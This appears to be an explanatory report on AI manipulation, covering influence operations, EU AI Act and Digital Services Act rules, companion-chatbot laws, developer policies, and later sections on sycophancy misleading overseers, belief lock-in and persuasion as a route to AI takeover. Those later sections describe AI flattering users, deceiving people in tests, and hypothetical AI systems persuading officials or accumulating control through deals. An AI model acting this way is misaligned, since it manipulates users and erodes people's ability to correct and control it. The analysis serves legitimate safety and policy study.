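OpenAI didn't attribute either campaign to a particular government agency. It found signs of a link between the Russian operators and Politology, a reported successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, and thought the Iranian operators resembled a firm for hire. Only OpenAI can see the banned accounts, so outsiders have to rely largely on its description of them, although they can read the published articles and official denials.

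OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 on its six-point scale of impact, where most campaigns get a 1 or a 2. These scores reflect how far the material spread. An official denial shows that a rumour worried the authorities, but not how many people believed it. How much AI added is also unclear. OpenAI was struck by how closely both campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. The comments, which were the most automated part of the Iranian operation, seem to have achieved the least.

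### Asking people whether they have been influenced

In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 23 per cent of American social media users said that something they saw there had changed their view of a political or social issue in the past year. In a more recent Pew survey, 48 per cent of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 per cent said it had such an effect on them. People tend to think that the media influence others more than them, a pattern psychologists call the third-person effect.

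To report correctly what changed their views, people have to notice the change, remember what they believed before and know what caused the change. Most people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete did not notice that their views had changed. People can also make the opposite error and credit a video with a change of mind that their friends would have brought about anyway.

Even people who notice manipulation may not object to it. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a companion chatbot's replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. The score was 74 out of 100 when the character grabbed the user's arm, 46 for a neutral farewell, and 43 when the chatbot promised to say one more thing. The last two scores were not statistically different, although people rated the promise as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The promise had also kept people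 talking longest. A company that relied on complaints to find its manipulative features would therefore remove the arm-grabbing but keep the promise to say one more thing.

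## How laws and company policies draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices. Its first two bans, which have applied since February 2025, concern manipulation. They don't define the word, but they require a regulator to establish a method of influence, an effect on behaviour and a level of harm.

### The EU bans, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions:

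- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

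The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explain these conditions with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law, according to the announcement *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly for viewers to notice. The Commission's first proposal for the Act covered only these, and manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Manipulative techniques typically exploit a person's biases or circumstances, and the Act covers them even if the person notices them but can't resist. So the law, unlike some philosophers, doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. Deceptive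 techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring that anyone meant to manipulate. It says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training text, or because they help it score well in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues for the point about training text. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors will usually be exempt too, if the company warns users about them and doesn't offer the chatbot for sensitive purposes such as health advice.

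The distortion has to be more than a minor influence. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, though for closely personalised manipulation they may consider its effect on a particular person. They don't have to wait until the effect has occurred.

Harm under Article 5 can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Bruises wouldn't normally be significant. Article 5 would cover a well-being chatbot that drives users to exercise without rest or water if a heart attack is a likely result, even though its maker wanted to improve their health. It would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 applies only where there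 is both process harm and outcome harm.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator must still show material distortion and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Examples of exploiting these vulnerabilities include a toy that gives a child digital rewards for climbing furniture and an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely. A case against a companion app that exploits lonely adults would therefore have to rely on the general ban.

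National authorities enforce both bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation of July 2026 added two more prohibitions to Article 5, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports. They took effect on 2 December and cover non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The bans on manipulation remain in force, but no case under them seems to be widely known yet.

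### A feed and a chatbot under Article 5

Suppose a feed keeps showing plane crash stories to a nervous flyer because she reads them, and she cancels a holiday. Or suppose a chatbot trained on users' ratings keeps agreeing with a man who thinks his colleagues are following him, and he resigns. The table shows what a regulator would have to prove under Article 5(1)(a).

| Condition | The feed | The chatbot |
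|---|---|---|
| Technique | The ranking exploits her anxiety, although every story is true | Agreement is a habit the system learned because users reward it, and not an occasional error |
| Distortion | She would probably have flown if she had seen a different feed | He would probably have stayed in his job without the chatbot's agreement |
| Significant harm | Hard to show, since a lost holiday is a small and temporary harm | Easier to show, since he has lost his income and his illness may have worsened |
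| Likely defence | She chose to read the stories and could have changed her settings | The company tested for flattery and tried to reduce it |

The company that runs the feed couldn't rely on the stories being true, because EU courts have held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. But the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and follows the user's preferences and controls. That defence is weaker if the feed made her want crash stories. To show that it did, the regulator would need to know what she would have wanted if she had seen a different feed, which is the baseline problem again.

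The case against the chatbot is stronger, mainly because the harm is greater. The company's defence would depend on its precautions, and it would be weakened by a release process with no specific test for sycophancy, like the one OpenAI admitted to in 2025. The regulator's main difficulty would be proving causation, because the man might have resigned anyway, and the guidelines excuse a company for outside events in a user's life that it couldn't foresee.

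However, the regulator needs only a plausible causal link and a reasonable likelihood of harm. It could therefore rely more on tests showing that the chatbot regularly confirms such suspicions than on one man's transcript. The existing experiments on flattery would only partly help, because the effects they measured are less serious than significant harm. If the man had a long-term mental illness, the regulator could also try Article 5(1)(b), but would have to show that the chatbot exploited the illness.

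### Rules about risk and design

Other EU rules don't depend on a particular user's decision. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation, roughly, as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This description fits a propaganda campaign better than a companion app that makes its users dependent. The code leaves companies to set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed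 it, while Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It added 38 people to its AI Office for this work and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

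For feeds, the more active law is the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The Commission can act if a company's assessment or precautions are inadequate, without tracing harm to any one user. It has announced three preliminary findings of this kind in 2026:

- In February it objected to features of TikTok such as infinite scroll, which it thinks can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports. The possible fine is 6 per cent of global turnover.
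- In July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook and told Meta to change key features or risk a fine, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).
- In November it turned to TikTok's recommendations themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them.

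The November finding resembles the case of the nervous flyer because it concerns true or harmless-looking items that become a problem through repetition. The Commission doesn't have to decide whether to call the result manipulation. But the companies can still contest all three findings, and a case-by-case approach is slow. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules instead.

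The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could extend a blacklist of designs and, in large cross-border cases, impose fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. Unlike the AI Act, Article 10 doesn't require significant harm. The proposal also recognises that a grave misfortune can make anyone vulnerable, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects only certain groups.

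A change to the definition of "transactional decision" may matter as much as the new ban. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term would explicitly include continuing to use a service. The law could then cover a companion chatbot that promises to say one more thing when users try to leave, even if they spend no money and lose only a minute.

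The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the plan still leaves too much responsibility with users. The evidence on autocomplete supports this objection, since people who don't notice an influence have no reason to turn it off. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the final law may be quite different.

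### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

American states have passed narrower rules about chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis procedure, and operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

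An inspector can easily check whether an app displays a reminder. But Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on their judgement, so such reminders probably do little about flattery. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use, but legislators dropped that clause before the bill passed.

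China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, addressed dependence in draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred companies from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover several of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Companies could not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. That clause may be hard to enforce, because a company can make people dependent without making dependence a goal.

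### What developers test for and what they tell their models

Developers' own two main tools are capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards and instructions that tell a model how to behave. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in its nine studies of covert persuasion, hadn't reached this threshold. The definition doesn't include a figure for how much beliefs must change, so outsiders can't easily check such judgements.

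OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category when it revised the framework in April 2025. The revised version concentrates on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and on risks that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for models, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

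This reasoning is partly right. Persuasion seldom causes sudden mass harm, and the trial on basic income suggests that a high laboratory score is a poor predictor of effects in ordinary use. But slow, widespread influence doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria, however large its total effect, and a new model's persuasiveness no longer triggers extra safeguards under the framework. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o came ten days after the change. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped it, because it covered how well a model can argue for a position, not whether it flatters people. As a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI has still committed to assessing harmful manipulation.

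Anthropic's policy for scaling up its models has also focused on other dangers, such as biological weapons. The company addresses manipulation mainly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under this document, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. It also accepts reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection.

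OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by leaving out relevant facts or stressing one side. It also tells them not to flatter users or encourage them to withdraw from other people. Both companies let their models write a persuasive essay on request, but OpenAI forbids political manipulation tailored to particular people or groups.

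Anthropic's disclosure question works well for a hidden sales pitch but less well for flattery, because a model could comfortably disclose that it agrees with the user. The reference to what people would endorse on reflection covers flattery better, but a model has to guess what a person would endorse, and long use of the model may have changed that. Neither document guarantees good behaviour, because training on approval can push a model away from the behaviour they describe.

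### Three objections to the legal test

Critics can fairly say that a harm test misses slow changes in what people want. The friendlier chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made people keener on AI companionship but did no measurable damage to their emotional health, so Article 5 would not cover them. The Commission's guidelines say that psychological harm can build up over time and that regulators should consider cumulative effects. This helps if the change eventually makes people ill, but not if they simply come to want something different. A defender of the law could reply that this limit is right, because officials would otherwise have to decide what people should want.

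Critics also complain that nobody can prove what a company, let alone a machine, intended. Article 5 largely avoids this problem by covering effects as well as objectives. Regulators must then prove causation, but companies hold the best evidence, such as A/B test results. Access to internal records and staff may therefore matter more to enforcement than a better definition of intent.

Businesses, by contrast, worry that a broad ban would cover advertising and education. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. The guidelines add that a language-learning program could use subliminal techniques if users freely agreed to them. They also state that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

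But the guidelines also describe persuasion as open about its aims, accurate and beneficial to both sides, and much ordinary advertising doesn't meet that standard. In practice, the requirement of significant harm is its main protection. The same requirement excludes gradual changes in preferences, so if lawmakers lowered it to cover those changes, they would also cover many advertisements that people now accept.

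## How present-day manipulation bears on risks from advanced AI

Laws such as the AI Act mainly address harm to people who use today's systems. Some researchers who study those systems also worry about much more capable ones, which could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Present-day manipulation could be relevant to these concerns in several ways. For example, manipulation and the pursuit of unintended goals could have the same cause in training, and an AI system could gain power by persuading people. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

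### A shared cause in training

The simplest argument is that developers train these systems on proxies such as clicks or approval, and a more capable system can find more ways to score well that developers didn't want. If so, manipulation will get worse as systems improve, unless developers improve the proxies at least as fast.

OpenAI's sycophantic update and the experiments with simulated users both show how a proxy can fail. It is less certain that greater capability makes the problem worse in practice, because a system may not do everything it is capable of. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues told it to promote, so a developer's choices can matter more than a model's ability to persuade.

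A commenter on *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* doubts that today's feeds are a good model for the danger from advanced AI. Most feeds optimize only for the user's next reaction, though they tend to make tastes more uniform because they favour popular items. The commenter regards this effect as accidental, like the changes television brought, and distinguishes it from influence that a system plans in order to get more reward.

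The same commenter expects advanced systems to be different because imitating people can't take a system beyond human performance, so developers will train it to achieve results over many steps. People are part of the world it acts in, and changing them is one way to get those results. AI agents have already deceived people during tests. Ammann, who wrote the essay, replies that the planning needn't happen inside one system. An economy in which AI makes most decisions could steer people's values even if no single system in it planned to. Today's feeds are good evidence that proxies fail, but weak evidence about whether a more capable system would plan to change its users.

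### Influence over the people who correct AI

Every method of keeping AI safe depends at some point on people, such as raters, developers, auditors or voters, noticing faults and acting on them. AI systems can influence all of these people. A fault that makes people more comfortable with a system can therefore keep them from noticing it. For example, users complain when a chatbot gets dates wrong but rate it higher when it flatters them.

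*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. It uses a version of a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers", but a user guesses "even numbers that rise by two" and asks a chatbot for more examples. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. These do obey the real rule. But if she assumes the chatbot picked them at random from everything the rule allows, she should become more confident in her guess, because a broader rule would probably have produced something like 3, 7, 50. Her only mistake is her assumption about how the chatbot chose the examples. A developer who believes a model is safe and asks it to help review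 its own test results could make the same mistake.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related "trust trap". When an assistant fits its user well, she trusts it and uses it more. Its influence on her then grows, which keeps her preferences close to those it learned at the start. If the assistant is also sycophantic, she may not notice that it no longer suits her, in which case being able to overrule it is of little use.

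People may also be less guarded with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. If people respond the same way on weightier subjects, the disclosures that New York and California require could make chatbots slightly more persuasive. However, most people care little about when to exercise and may argue harder about abortion or their own jobs.

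Influence over officials could do more damage than influence over ordinary users. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers AI advisers that push particular false claims on a government. They might do so because a foreign state had tampered with their training to give them a secret loyalty, or because they sought power themselves. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. A sceptic can answer that leaders have always had biased advisers and cope by hearing from several with different interests. That works less well if all the advisers consult the same model, or if the questions become too technical for anyone in the room to judge the answers.

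In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval of a sycophantic update more weight than a correct warning from expert testers. This supports the worry about correction, but only partly, because the company withdrew the update within days. Users noticed the flattery because it was crude, and a subtler fault might have lasted much longer.

### Serving preferences that the system shapes

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. That goal means little if the system can change what those people want, as the case of Alice and her assistant illustrates. The commenter on Ammann's essay points out that even a completely benevolent company would have this problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person's values are legitimate.

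With advanced AI, such changes could reach more people and be harder to reverse. Linch (2026) warns in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could entrench preferences that people wouldn't have reached through a better process of reflection. Even a friendly system could do this. For example, an AI adviser that is sincerely mistaken about a moral question, but argues for its view better than any philosopher can argue against it, might convert most of humanity. The mistake could be very hard to expose, because there is no test for moral arguments comparable to checking a mathematical proof by computer.

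Companies give their models rules against manipulation. These rules help when people can recognise the forbidden behaviour, but they help less when a user's preferences change slowly through many harmless-looking conversations.

The argument shows that satisfaction is an unreliable measure of success, but not how unreliable it is. That depends on how much a system can change what people want. Kirk and colleagues found an increase in demand for AI companionship that matters to a company selling companions, but a system would need far larger effects to make people want whatever it supplies.

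### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI does most of the work and the state gets its taxes from AI companies, that reason largely disappears.

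Another premise of the argument is that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one system also spread to the others, as when a rich company uses its money to shape both laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to influence anything important or even secure food and energy for themselves.

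Manipulation enters this argument mainly through culture. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, an idea that ruined a community tended to die out with it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this limit, because machines could keep spreading an idea that harms people. AI could also test new variants of an idea much faster, much as A/B tests have already helped make online content more addictive. People develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as distrust of spam, but this takes years.

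One early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been slight, but the personality has persisted partly because models reproduce it easily, and not because people benefit from it.

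Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a similar loop for beliefs. Many users and one AI system try to estimate some unknown quantity. The AI learns from what users believe, and the users learn from the AI. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence. Each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence in circulation by

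number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. With 100 users and both values at 0.05, the product is 0.25. The echo fades, new evidence outweighs it, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With both values at 0.2, the product is 4. Old confidence then grows much faster than evidence arrives, and the group settles on a wrong value and stays there.

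The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem doesn't establish how wrong that value is. In the model, users make independent errors, which largely cancel out in a large group, so the group could settle very near the truth. But real people often share misconceptions, and shared errors don't cancel out. The model also omits fact-checking and whatever an AI learns from sources other than its users. A huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either, since people tend to trust each member less as the group grows.

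Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about a contested question. The authority's opinions came entirely from the agents. The agents converged near one extreme on all four questions tested. The same small model played the authority and every agent, which probably made agreement easier than it would be among people.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They examined a year of conversations from about 167,000 people on a website that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in the users' own messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested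 that updates reduced variety, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have brought different tasks to a new model. The messages also show what people asked a chatbot about, which isn't the same as what they believe.

A model that could recognise when people were repeating its own earlier claims would weaken the feedback loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to discount reports that only pass on earlier ones. In simulated loops, this reduced drift and two measures of error by 65 to 91 per cent on average, depending on the model and the measure. Recognising repeated claims would be harder in ordinary use, because people rarely mention that they got an opinion from a chatbot.

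Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as a scenario by Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the work on user tampering. In her scenario, manipulation combines with security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations until society collapses. Jedlička replies that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that societies rarely slide into catastrophe without opposition.

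Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance, but they argue that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors, and that companies would use their wealth to influence the state and the public. They may underestimate how quickly voters can turn against an industry. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, however, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a major social conflict.

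The experiments on persuasion and attachment bear on only a small part of this argument. They show that AI can shift opinions and compete with friends as a source of comfort, which fits the argument's account of culture. They don't test whether states and companies would stop serving people they no longer needed, which is a question about economics and politics.

### Persuasion as a route to takeover

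Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. An AI system that could persuade people to act for it wouldn't need robots or weapons of its own. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, makes the case in five steps:

1. AI persuasion is already within the human range.
2. It could go well beyond the best human persuaders, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
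3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.
4. It could also be catastrophic without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs at a time when societies need to make good decisions about AI.
5. People should therefore do much more to prevent and counteract it.

Linch calls an AI's persuasion "superhuman" if the AI is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It doesn't need hypnosis or a magic phrase that nobody can resist. Persuasion in this sense includes building relationships and movements, and changing what people expect others to do. For instance, a coup may succeed because each general believes that the others support it.

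In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI could gain great power without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that really is in her interest and show her the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The job carried almost no formal authority, but Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. Senators got seats they valued more, and he gained influence over them, although many disliked and distrusted him.

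An AI system could do the same for millions of people. Each deal would benefit the person who accepted it, and the AI would use what it gained to find more deals. Suppose a hospital manager can halve waiting times by giving such a system control of the hospital's schedules. She may not want the system to become so powerful, but if she refuses, her patients wait longer and the system loses only one hospital out of thousands. Thousands of managers could each make a sensible decision and together give the system more power than any of them wanted it to have.

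Most definitions of manipulation would not cover this. The manager gets true information and good reasons, so there is no trickery, and Klenk's carelessness account doesn't apply either. Rules against manipulation would help only if the system concealed something, such as how much control it already had. Competition between AI systems might limit what any one of them could gain, and a person might have her own AI to compare offers. But Binder suspects that the best system would find better deals, grow richer and increase its lead.

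### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) note that some influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Sceptics add that the best human persuaders may be less remarkable than they seem. Famous politicians usually rise once or twice, in circumstances that suit them, and hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. If luck and willing audiences explain most of these persuaders' success, an AI may have little room to do better.

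*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that a modest advantage could be enough if an AI used it on the right people. It suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easier to win over than most people, because they expect AI to turn out well and are attached to what they have built. An AI that controlled one such company through its chief executive could reach nearly everyone through the company's products. This is speculation about a few individuals, and an AI that won over an optimistic chief executive would still have to persuade or get round the board, staff and government. Binder's argument is a better answer to the ceiling objection, because finding good deals depends on knowing what people want rather than overcoming their resistance.

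The other main objection is that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments, including in the trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot. Tadepalli infers that AI may also fall short of its test scores on other tasks without a clear right answer, including parts of AI research. Persuasion is one of the few such tasks where researchers can compare test scores with real results, and the scores greatly overstated those results.

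That evidence mostly concerns voters, whose attention is hard to get. A chief executive or minister who consults an AI adviser every day is already paying attention, so small effects on voters don't rule out large effects on leaders. But the laboratory results don't show that large effects are likely either. AI beat expert debaters largely by giving strangers more information in a few minutes, which is quite different from winning and keeping a powerful person's trust over several years.

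After seeing new evidence in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. If automated research comes first, superhuman persuasion would be one of many new abilities, and measures aimed only at persuasion would achieve less.

### Where present and future priorities agree and differ

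Critics object that talk of AI takeover draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. A family whose son became deluded while talking to a chatbot needs a safer product this year. Speculation about future power can also suit AI companies, because it makes their products sound impressive while leaving their present liability largely undiscussed.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in survey experiments published in 2025. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public concern, but it doesn't show how research funders or legislators divide their money and time, which are more limited than concern.

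Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing researchers into near-term and long-term camps is a mistake, because the problems are connected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, say that the division mixes up four questions: whether the work concerns present or much more advanced systems, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are.

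Whether an AI system exists today doesn't determine how soon its effects will appear or how severe they will be. A present-day companion app that makes a teenager dependent does immediate and fairly moderate harm. Present systems could also begin to lock in false beliefs, with effects that are distant, uncertain and possibly extreme. Calling the first risk "near-term" and the second "long-term" obscures that both might start with the same chatbot.

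Several measures would help with both kinds of problem.

| Measure | Benefit now | Benefit with more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for flattery and hidden aims before release | Fewer products that mislead their users | Practice at detecting models that mislead their developers |
| Giving outside investigators access to company records | Better evidence of what harmed a user | Less reliance on a developer's own assurances |
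| Following regular users for months or years | Earlier signs of dependence | Evidence of whether influence builds up |
| Getting advice from several unrelated models and from people | Protection against one chatbot's slant | No single system controls what a leader hears |

Other measures help mainly with either present-day manipulation or risks from advanced AI. Crisis procedures and an easy way to leave a conversation protect people who use companion apps, but would hardly hinder an AI trying to gain power. Checking whether someone has planted a secret loyalty in a model, or limiting how much of an AI company a model may run, does little to protect a lonely teenager using one of those apps. Linch now leans towards making a pause in AI development a greater priority, but a pause would leave today's chatbots and feeds as they are.

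Binder's honest dealmaker would break no rule against manipulation, so it calls for a different response. Governments would have to limit how much access and control any one system could accumulate, even when everyone who dealt with it was better off. These limits would be closer to competition policy than to consumer protection, and would forbid some deals that both sides wanted.
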